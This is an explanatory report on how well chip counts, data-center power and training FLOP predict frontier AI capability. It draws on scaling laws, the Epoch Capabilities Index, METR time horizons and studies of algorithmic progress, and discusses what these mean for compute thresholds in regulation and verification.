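# How well chip counts, power draw and training FLOP predict the capability of frontier AI models

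## What is counted, and what it means to predict capability

In artificial intelligence, "compute" means both the hardware that trains and runs AI models and the amount of calculation that hardware performs. Analysts use three measures of compute to judge from outside how capable a company's or a country's models are, or soon could be: the number of AI chips, the electrical power the chips draw, and the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, set the first legal threshold based on training operations, and the European Union's AI Act set another in 2024.

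All three measures are proxies for capability. Governments worry about what a model can do, such as finding holes in software or helping someone build a weapon, but this is hard to write into an agreement because nobody knows a model's abilities until it has been built and tested. Even then, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out in *Verification of Frontier AI*, many properties are hard to verify directly, including for the developer. The Board sees more promise in compute. Frontier training requires it, large clusters of chips are bulky enough to detect, and chips can't be copied the way data or algorithms can. Chips can also be counted, TSMC makes roughly 90% of the advanced ones, and few companies own many of them. The Board lists the total number of AI chips in use, their energy consumption and their computing capability among the things inspectors could verify.

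A competing measure, perplexity, reflects capability more directly than a chip count does. It measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text, so lower is better. In December 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time and had suggested using it to help pace AI development. But an outsider can learn a model's perplexity only from the developer or by running the model, whereas chips and power leave physical traces.

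### The quantities and the two identities

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The chip count of a site, company or country is the number of accelerators installed there. Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total computing rate.

FLOP (floating-point operations) measures an amount of arithmetic, counted in operations such as additions and multiplications. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations that hardware performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares FLOP to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

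Training FLOP is the total number of floating-point operations used to train one model, but the total depends on which stages of training are counted. A model is first pre-trained on a very large body of text. It then goes through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* found no agreed standard for what to count. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's AI Act counts everything that enhances the model before release, including synthetic data and fine-tuning. The article assumes that the later stages use little compute by comparison. That assumption is now less reliable, since Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, reports a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning at the leading laboratories. A total that omits reinforcement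 learning probably understates training compute by more than it once did.

Facility power is the electricity a data center draws, in watts, for the chips, the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling.

Two identities connect these quantities:

> Training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × time

> Facility power = chips × watts per chip, including the rest of the server × facility overhead

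Utilization is the share of a chip's peak rate that the training run achieves. Facility overhead is the whole building's electricity use divided by the computing equipment's, so an overhead of 1.2 means that cooling and losses add another 20%.

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s (roughly the rate of an H100), could perform 10^19 operations per second. At 40% utilization it performs 4 × 10^18, so a 90-day run, which lasts about 7.8 million seconds, comes to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is three times the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the server, network and cooling, the site draws 14 MW.

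Dividing the first identity by the second makes the chips cancel:

> Training FLOP = facility power × time × (peak FLOP/s × utilization) ÷ (watts per chip × overhead)

The last two brackets together give the facility's energy efficiency in useful operations per joule. In the example, it is 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s divided by 1,400 W, or about 2.9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. Calculating training FLOP from power and duration requires this number, which depends on which chips the facility uses and how well the engineers use them. With chips half as efficient, the same run would need 28 MW.

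The identities are true by definition, but it is easy to put the wrong number into them. The chip count in the first one should include only the chips used for the run. A developer with 10,000 accelerators may use a third of them for the final run and the rest for experiments and serving users. This share, the allocation, makes little difference to how the site looks from outside, so estimating it requires other information.

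The link between training FLOP and capability is empirical, not an identity. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* distinguishes loss, the error in a model's predictions, from the ability to complete concrete tasks. Loss falls smoothly and regularly as training compute rises, while task ability improves unevenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, where the score jumped. Critics argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. They may be right about the cause, but a nearly correct answer is still of little use to someone who needs the exact sum.

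### The yardsticks: ECI and time horizon

Any claim about how well compute predicts capability therefore depends on how one scores capability. Two scores dominate the discussion.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale by combining their results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for a model of a given ability. Harder benchmarks have curves higher on the scale, and some curves are steeper than others. Because many models share some benchmarks, the fit can compare an old model with a new one even if nobody ran them on the same tests. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the 20-point gap does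 not mean that GPT-5 is 15% better.

The record ECI score stood at 174 after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that Fable 5.2 lies above the trend of earlier reasoning models. Epoch had just changed its statistical method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents a method for comparing models directly. It gives Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves a 28% probability that the order of the two models is wrong.

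ECI also inherits the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to the tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) do so more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between open and closed models. This would affect comparisons of the United States and China, because most of the strong Chinese models in Epoch's 2025 table are open-weight.

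METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit with a plainer meaning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then had models attempt the same tasks, around eight runs per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model they fitted a logistic curve, which can be written

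> ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b ln t

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes humans time t. At p = 50% the left side is zero, which gives a horizon of e^(a/b). The same curve yields an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

The first paper gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. By the spring of 2026 METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. The reason is that only 31 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged test take a human eight hours or longer (METR 2026).

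Two later analyses tested METR's time horizon estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data on 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined the human times, which rest on few attempts and sometimes on guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is therefore more reliable than the horizons, though ErnestScribbler concedes that it could also change if stronger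 people did the harder tasks.

Measured capability also depends on which tasks are tested. METR's original suite covered only software and research, and *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) acknowledges that abilities vary greatly across kinds of task. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but lagged where judgment matters. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

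Data from inside the laboratories add to the doubt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The 50% mark on that work must then be around two hours, far below the horizon METR measured months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses the stricter 80% mark and gets 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that convert ECI into time horizons are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how the horizon is defined. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may work up to ten times faster, but that would still leave a factor of three or four. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a small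 test by Epoch in which six models attempted real tasks from its staff. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

When Epoch launched ECI, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. Both measures work best for ranking models and tracking trends on tasks that a computer can check. Neither is a reliable guide to how useful a model is in absolute terms, so a compute measure that predicts ECI well may still be a poor predictor of absolute usefulness.

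### Three meanings of "predict"

A measure can "predict" capability in three senses, which matter to different users. Someone who wants to know which of two rivals is ahead needs a measure that explains differences between models released at the same time. A forecaster needs one that explains growth over years. The drafters of a limit need a ceiling, meaning assurance that nobody who stays under a given quantity can build a model above a given capability. A measure that works for one purpose can fail for another. Release date, for example, tracks ECI closely over the years but cannot distinguish two models released on the same day.

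The April 2025 scores in Epoch AI's December 2025 table give an idea of how much models' capabilities differ at one time.

| Model | Developer | Date in April 2025 | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 | 146.8 | 143.9–148.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 9 | 144.0 | 141.1–146.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 29 | 139.3 | 133.6–141.5 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 9 | 138.7 | 134.5–140.6 |
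| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 5 | 132.7 | 122.8–134.7 |

Scores for models from a single month differ by up to 14 points, more than half of the 24 points by which the best score rose in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A good measure should account for the gap between o3 and Llama 4 Maverick, but it should not be judged on how it orders Qwen3 and Grok 3, because their intervals overlap almost entirely.

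Growth over years is an easier test to pass, because two rising quantities will correlate whether or not one drives the other. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. Capability also grew over that period, as did nearly everything else in the industry. Periods when one quantity changes pace are a better test. According to Bogaart and colleagues, growth in the world's quarterly additions of AI computing capacity fell from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Yet Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score climbed about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. World capacity is very different from the training FLOP of the best model, and chips take time to turn into models, so this comparison refutes little by itself, but it does show that growth in a national or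 global chip total can slow while frontier capability speeds up.

A dispute about Anthropic concerns the same point. The company gave outside researchers access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, but called that share very uncertain. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot resolve the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most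 informative.

A ceiling sets only an upper limit, so it can hold even where the other kinds of prediction fail. Models can still differ widely below it. The first identity gives a hard ceiling on training FLOP. In the worked example, 10,000 chips cannot exceed 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, even at 100% utilization.

It is harder to turn the bound on FLOP into a bound on capability, because developers keep learning to get more from each operation. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds* estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held, a cap of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would, three years after signing, allow capabilities that took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP at signing. The article therefore recommends using thresholds as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny of a model, with a mechanism for revising the number.

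## How closely capability follows training FLOP

Training FLOP is the compute measure most directly related to the finished model. Researchers first linked it to how well a model predicts text, and only later to what the model can do.

### Scaling laws for pretraining

During pretraining, a language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

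In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Studies of this kind train models of many sizes, measure the loss of each and fit a curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give the two usual formulas:

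> L = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β + e
>
> L = c ÷ C^γ + h

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D the number of training tokens and C the training FLOP, which for the standard architecture is about 6 × N × D. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The last term in each formula is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because human text is partly unpredictable.

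The experimenters vary model size (N), the number of training tokens (D) or both within one model family, so that the architecture, type of data and training recipe hardly change. This makes the curves clean, but each curve describes only one recipe.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the fit L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7 for the 2022 law, where L is the loss, C is training FLOP and 1.7 is the floor. The loss above the floor is about 0.20 at 10^24 FLOP and 0.14 at 10^25, so ten times the compute reduces it by 30%. Halving it takes about 88 times the compute. The exponent from the 2020 work was only 0.057, which gives a 12% reduction for ten times the compute. The 2022 law assumes the best split of compute between parameters and data, so a model with ten times the parameters is trained on ten times the text, which takes 100 times the FLOP.

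A smooth fall in loss is weaker evidence about skills, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary arithmetic, which matters for so few tokens that a model can acquire the skill or miss it with little effect on the average. Benchmark scores also tend to trace an S-shape as compute grows, because they have a floor at the level of guessing and a ceiling at or below 100%. Companies also train models further between pretraining and release, which changes scores without changing pretraining FLOP.

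### Families of published models

Published models are a harder test because their developers used different data and methods. Ruan and colleagues collected 77 base models, which have had only pretraining, in 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer built to the same recipe in several sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They gathered scores on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that explain most of the differences between models. One general component explained nearly 80% of the variation.

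Within each family this component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training FLOP, with an R² above 0.9. (R² is the share of variation that a fitted line accounts for, with 1 a perfect fit.) The relation is

> capability = θ × log(FLOP) + ν

where θ and ν differ from family to family. Some families get more capability from the same compute. FLOP therefore ranks the members of one family well, but someone comparing two companies' models also needs both companies' θ and ν, and can estimate those only after testing several models from each. The high R² is also less impressive than it looks. Most families have only three to five sizes, and a straight line will pass close to almost any four points that rise steadily.

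Benchmark scores predicted capability across model families where training FLOP didn't. Ruan and colleagues fitted a model to systems weaker than GPT-3.5 and used it to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which require a series of actions. They based the prediction on GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, since OpenAI has not published its training FLOP. They also found that several skills that had seemed to appear suddenly followed a smooth S-curve once they plotted enough models by their scores on other benchmarks. This eases the worry about unpredictable jumps, but an outsider can't see those scores before the model exists.

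### The best score a budget allows

A regulator who caps training FLOP cares more about the best model somebody could build under the cap than about a typical one. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how capable the best models are at each level of pretraining FLOP. They took results for about 5,000 models, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. Most of these models are post-trained, meaning that somebody trained a base model further on instructions, feedback or specialist data. They assigned each model the pretraining FLOP of its base model, so hundreds of models derived from Meta's Llama 3 8B have the same FLOP value.

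For each of six benchmarks they fitted a curve along the 98th percentile, the score that 98% of models at a given FLOP should fall short of:

> attainable score = s + r × σ(a + b × log10 FLOP)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-curve from 0 to 1, where s sets the bottom of the curve and r its height. The analysis uses the 98th percentile rather than the best score because single results can be outliers. For example, one model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 0.83 on a reasoning test where the next-best model on the same base scored 0.36.

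| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Curve in later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 0.83 | some early drift |
| BBH | varied hard reasoning tasks | 0.70 | stable |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge across many subjects | 0.56 | stable |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition mathematics | 0.54 | rising |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps | 0.54 | stable |
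| GPQA | graduate-level science | 0.42 | stable |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves hold over time by sorting the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the rest covering the three quarters up to March 2025. They fitted a curve to each period and checked it against the next. If a curve holds, 98% of the new models should fall below it. The actual share differed from 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored FLOP.

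Those figures measure only how many models fell below the curve, not how far off the predicted scores were. A line drawn at a perfect score would have every model below it and miss the 98% target by only two points, so it would beat the fitted curve on this measure without predicting anything. Zhang and colleagues also report the pinball loss, which penalizes a curve for being too far above the models as well as too far below. Knowing FLOP cut this loss by about 21%, so it helps moderately in locating the upper edge.

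Each of these tests also looked only one quarter ahead, and a treaty would last much longer. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves allow a longer check because they run to March 2026. On most benchmarks the old curves still lay above nearly all of these models, and mathematics was again the main exception. In a separate fit by model size, the attainable score at 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP, and the table above gives 0.54 for mathematics at that amount of compute. The two fits use different data, but the gap suggests that a FLOP limit calibrated on mathematics would have gone out of date within a year or two.

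The study's most useful finding for setting a compute limit is that a base model trained with more FLOP often scores lower than one trained with less, while the best post-trained scores rise much more consistently with FLOP. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, base models already score close to the best post-trained models of similar FLOP. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval they score far lower, because a base model may have abilities that it shows only after further training. Training FLOP is therefore a better predictor of what developers can eventually get a model to do than of its score when pretraining ends.

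Part of this contrast comes from the method. The fitted curve cannot fall, because Zhang and colleagues required b to be zero or more, and drawing the edge over hundreds of descendants smooths out the bad luck that can lower a single base model's score. They also acknowledge that the true edge could be higher if an under-represented group has a better recipe. The leading laboratories are the obvious candidates. The leaderboard's most common base models have between half a billion and 72 billion parameters, while the largest known training run used around 500 times the 10^24 FLOP in the table.

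### The scatter, model by model

Data on individual models show that training FLOP only loosely determines a benchmark score. Epoch AI compares models' estimated training FLOP with their accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which guessing scores about 25%. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP barely beat guessing, and above that level accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in FLOP. The models below come from the same data and all date from a 13-month span.

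| Model | Developer | Released | Training FLOP | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
| DBRX | Databricks | March 2024 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 30% |
| Llama 3-70B | Meta | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | Meta | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 45% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 34% |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu AI | June 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 36% |
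| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | OpenAI | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

The standard errors are two to four points, so small differences could be noise. But DeepSeek-V2 beat Mistral Large by eight points with about a tenth of the compute, and the two were released only three months apart. The trend line predicts that Mistral Large would lead by about 12 points. Denain (2025) notes in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that newer models tend to outperform older ones trained with the same FLOP.

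Epoch finds that accuracy on MATH Level 5 also rises with FLOP. Zhang and colleagues fitted only the upper edge of the scores from a collection of frontier models. They found a clear rise on GPQA but none on MATH Level 5 or on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Once the best models have nearly solved a test, extra compute can raise their scores very little.

### ECI and time horizon against FLOP

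Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind ECI and used it to measure how capability scales with FLOP. They fitted

> capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

within families that share a training recipe. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's and each with four models. The slope k came out at 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, an average of 0.168.

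Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 of these units and 20 ECI points apart, so one unit corresponds to roughly 24 ECI points. Ten times the training FLOP, with the recipe unchanged, therefore adds about 9 ECI points, or between 7 and 11 depending on the family. Epoch AI estimates that the training FLOP of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would add about 6 points a year. The ECI record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering. Growth in training FLOP would account for less than half of that rise, and the rest has to come from better methods, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

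METR's time horizon follows training FLOP in a similar way, but with more noise. A LessWrong post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, matched METR's 50% horizons with Epoch's estimates of training FLOP across developers. A tenfold increase in FLOP went with a horizon about five times longer, with an R² of 0.73. Release date fitted the horizons better than FLOP did. For four GPT models alone, the multiple was 3.2 and the fit was much tighter, though four points are hardly enough to estimate a slope. The Llama slopes can be used as a check, because 5 ECI points matched one doubling of the time horizon at ECI's launch, so 9 points would multiply the horizon by about 3.6.

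*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) holds the training recipe fixed by comparing models within each of two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It plots the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training FLOP. With a separate intercept for each family, a single shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The relationship was nearly linear over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top.

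The suspected cause of the flattening was that Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same amount of text, which left the largest model short of data for its size. Replacing each model's actual FLOP with the minimum FLOP needed to reach the same loss under the 2022 scaling law raised the shared R² to 0.95.

Whitfill and colleagues' fit between training FLOP and time horizon is the closest anyone has reported, but it rests on little data. The 30 points come from two model families, and some models supply several points because most horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, once per benchmark. Llama's horizons were measured directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. Time horizon is also an uneven measure of ability. In Nguyen and Fithian's refit of METR's data, task difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability across that range multiplies a model's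 horizon. A straight line fitted there would underestimate the ability needed to go from one hour to ten.

### Do returns to compute diminish?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that large compute budgets buy a temporary lead. Their model compares a developer who spends $1,000 on training every year with a leader who starts from the same sum and then raises spending 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which gives 1.4 times more FLOP per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each FLOP worth 2.8 times more. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. The difference in loss after t years is

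> gap = 1070 × [(3.9^t × C)^−0.155 − (14^t × C)^−0.155]

where C is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10^20 FLOP. The gap opens, peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, and then closes. By the tenth year the leader spends some 340,000 times as much, yet its advantage in loss has shrunk to about 0.09. Both models are approaching the same floor, and the leader, being nearer, has less left to gain. With the smaller exponent from the 2020 scaling law the peak comes after roughly ten years. If the argument is right, a cap on total compute wouldn't keep today's frontier abilities from spreading, as Gundlach and colleagues conclude.

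The scaling law's mathematics is sound for loss, but what it implies for capability depends on how the two are related. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss that more compute can reduce. If capability tracks the loss itself, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. If it tracks the logarithm of the remaining reducible loss, every tenfold increase adds the same amount, and a developer with ten times its rival's compute keeps a constant lead. A lead of 9 ECI points would equal about eight months of progress at the recent frontier rate.

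Gundlach and colleagues defend loss as a proxy for capability partly by fitting scores on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, as an S-curve of loss. The leader's advantage again rises and then falls. But no model in their data scored above 80%, so the fitted curve levels off there and forces the scores to converge. They acknowledge that a higher ceiling would change the size of the gap. The leader's advantage lasts longer when a task needs several correct answers in a row.

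To tell which of two models predicts human writing better, with a 5% chance of error, an ideal observer needs a number of tokens equal to about 2.65 divided by the difference in the models' loss. This number grows slowly as the models' losses get closer. Models trained with 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP would differ by 0.03 in loss, so by this formula the observer could tell them apart after fewer than 100 tokens.

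The evidence from real models is mixed on whether each tenfold increase in training FLOP brings the same gain in capability. Ho and colleagues found capability roughly linear in the logarithm of FLOP, which favors constant gains, although the lowest of their three slopes belongs to Llama 3.1, the most recent family. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found smaller gains at higher FLOP. It relates MMLU-Pro scores to training FLOP, with separate terms for release period and developer, and expresses the scores as log-odds to remove most of the effect of the 100% ceiling. Among major developers, the slope was 1.10 for models below the median FLOP and 0.47 for those above it, so a given multiple of compute went with less than half the gain in log-odds in the upper group.

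That is the most direct sign of diminishing returns, but the samples are small. In the same regression, DeepSeek's estimated advantage over the baseline developer is strongly negative below the median and strongly positive above it, which suggests that the regression does not cleanly separate the effect of the company from the effect of compute.

Gundlach and colleagues' own data are also inconclusive, as they acknowledge. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have closed most of their gap with the best models, but price is a poor proxy for training compute because a developer can make a cheap model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of an expensive one. When they compared models by parameter count, a closer proxy, the gap stayed constant or widened. They also limit their argument to models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. They say they are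 uncertain about models that learn by reinforcement or from self-generated data, and the leading models now do both.

### Compute, methods and the calendar

Training methods improved over the same years that training budgets grew, so a line fitted to capability against training FLOP across those years overstates the effect of compute.

Estimates from Ho and colleagues show how large the error can be. They put the true slope at 0.168 capability units per unit of ln(FLOP), and the gain from better methods at about 0.30 units a year at constant compute. Frontier training FLOP grows fivefold a year, which is 1.61 units of ln(FLOP), so frontier capability rises by 0.168 × 1.61 + 0.30 = 0.57 units a year. A naive fit attributes all of this rise to compute and gets a slope of 0.57 / 1.61 = 0.35, about twice the true value. Using this slope to predict the effect of halving a training budget would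 overstate the loss of capability by the same factor.

A high correlation between training FLOP and capability proves little, because release date alone also predicts capability well. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between its own capability measure and release date over 757 models. Epoch AI warns that because general capability correlates strongly with both date and compute, the measured correlations depend on which models are included. A reply to the LessWrong post notes that METR chose models near the frontier of their day, so its sample allows few of the comparisons between large and small models from the same month that would isolate the effect of compute.

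*One Capability or Many?* (2026) extracted a main capability factor from many benchmarks and found that release date explained about half of its variation. Adjusting every benchmark for date reduced the factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty interval for that drop includes zero. Among the 58 models with available training FLOP, adjusting for date alone reduced the share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and FLOP reduced it by 9.3. If FLOP carried information of its own, one would expect adjusting for both to reduce the share more. With so few models the result may be noise, but it doesn't support the idea that FLOP adds much once the date is known.

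Comparing models within a family, as Ruan, Ho, Whitfill and their colleagues did, works better because the recipe stays the same. Comparing models of the same date also works better. However, the within-family slopes are modest and uncertain, and the same-date comparisons are noisy, as the scatter in the table of GPQA scores shows.

There is a serious case that crediting compute with both effects is partly right. Whitfill and colleagues set it out in a small model. The time horizon depends on A × C, where C is the compute of the training run and A is the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve A by running experiments, which consume compute E:

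> dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent β allows for new ideas getting harder to find, and λ measures how strongly experiments speed up progress. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so A must grow at λ/β times the growth rate of E. In that case, if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows in proportion to that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

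On this view, methods improve largely because compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows later in the decade. Under those projections, systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay would be seven years at 80% reliability.

If experiments drive progress, a company's or country's total compute could predict capability over several years better than the FLOP of any single run, which leaves the experiments out. But the model assumes that compute is the only input to research. METR's October assessment of Anthropic attributed most of a doubling in the pace of progress to AI's help with the research, which is evidence against that assumption. The test on Llama and Qwen can't settle the issue, because it shows only that horizon rises with FLOP when methods are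 fixed. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that many other models would imply the same.

### Missing numbers

Training FLOP estimates are also missing for many of the most capable models. In Epoch's GPQA table, the FLOP column is blank for Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The entry for GPT-4o is "Not known", with a remark that the model is more capable than GPT-4. Denain notes that the published trends leave out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, for lack of an estimate. The LessWrong post also lacked estimates for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude 4 models.

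The available training FLOP figures vary in quality. Meta reported the figure for Llama 3.1-405B in its technical paper, and anyone can check it by multiplying the model's parameter count by the number of training tokens and by 6. Epoch estimated GPT-4's training FLOP from scattered public information, with a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, more than a fivefold range. Epoch based its Mistral Large figure on a newspaper report that the company spent under €20 million. It divided that amount by an assumed €1.90 per chip-hour and multiplied the result by the speed of an H100 at an assumed 30% utilization. The GLM-4 estimate rests on a speculative parameter count and could be ten times too high or too low.

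These gaps distort the fits in more than one direction. Random errors in FLOP tend to flatten a fitted slope and lower its R², so the true relation could be tighter than the published ones. Leaving out the closed models tilts the sample toward open-weight models and toward the period before reasoning models, when pretraining made up nearly all of the compute. Anyone who estimates a model's undisclosed FLOP from its apparent capability would build the expected correlation into the data. In one reply to the LessWrong post, a commenter describes asking o3 to guess an "effective training compute" for each of OpenAI's models, but warns that the exercise doesn't really make sense.

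As of July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen 24 points since GPT-5's release in August 2025, but Epoch listed no larger run to compare with that rise.

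## Why the same training FLOP yields different capability

Developers can get more capability from the same training FLOP by finding better methods or using it for a different kind of training. They can also increase capability without changing the training by letting the finished model do more computation each time someone uses it.

### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given training FLOP buys. Researchers usually express its growth as the yearly fall in the compute that a fixed level of performance requires. If a level takes F₀ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

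> F(t) = F₀ ÷ g^t

Estimates of g range from barely above 1 to almost 60. Much of the disagreement arises because people hold different things fixed and compare different models.

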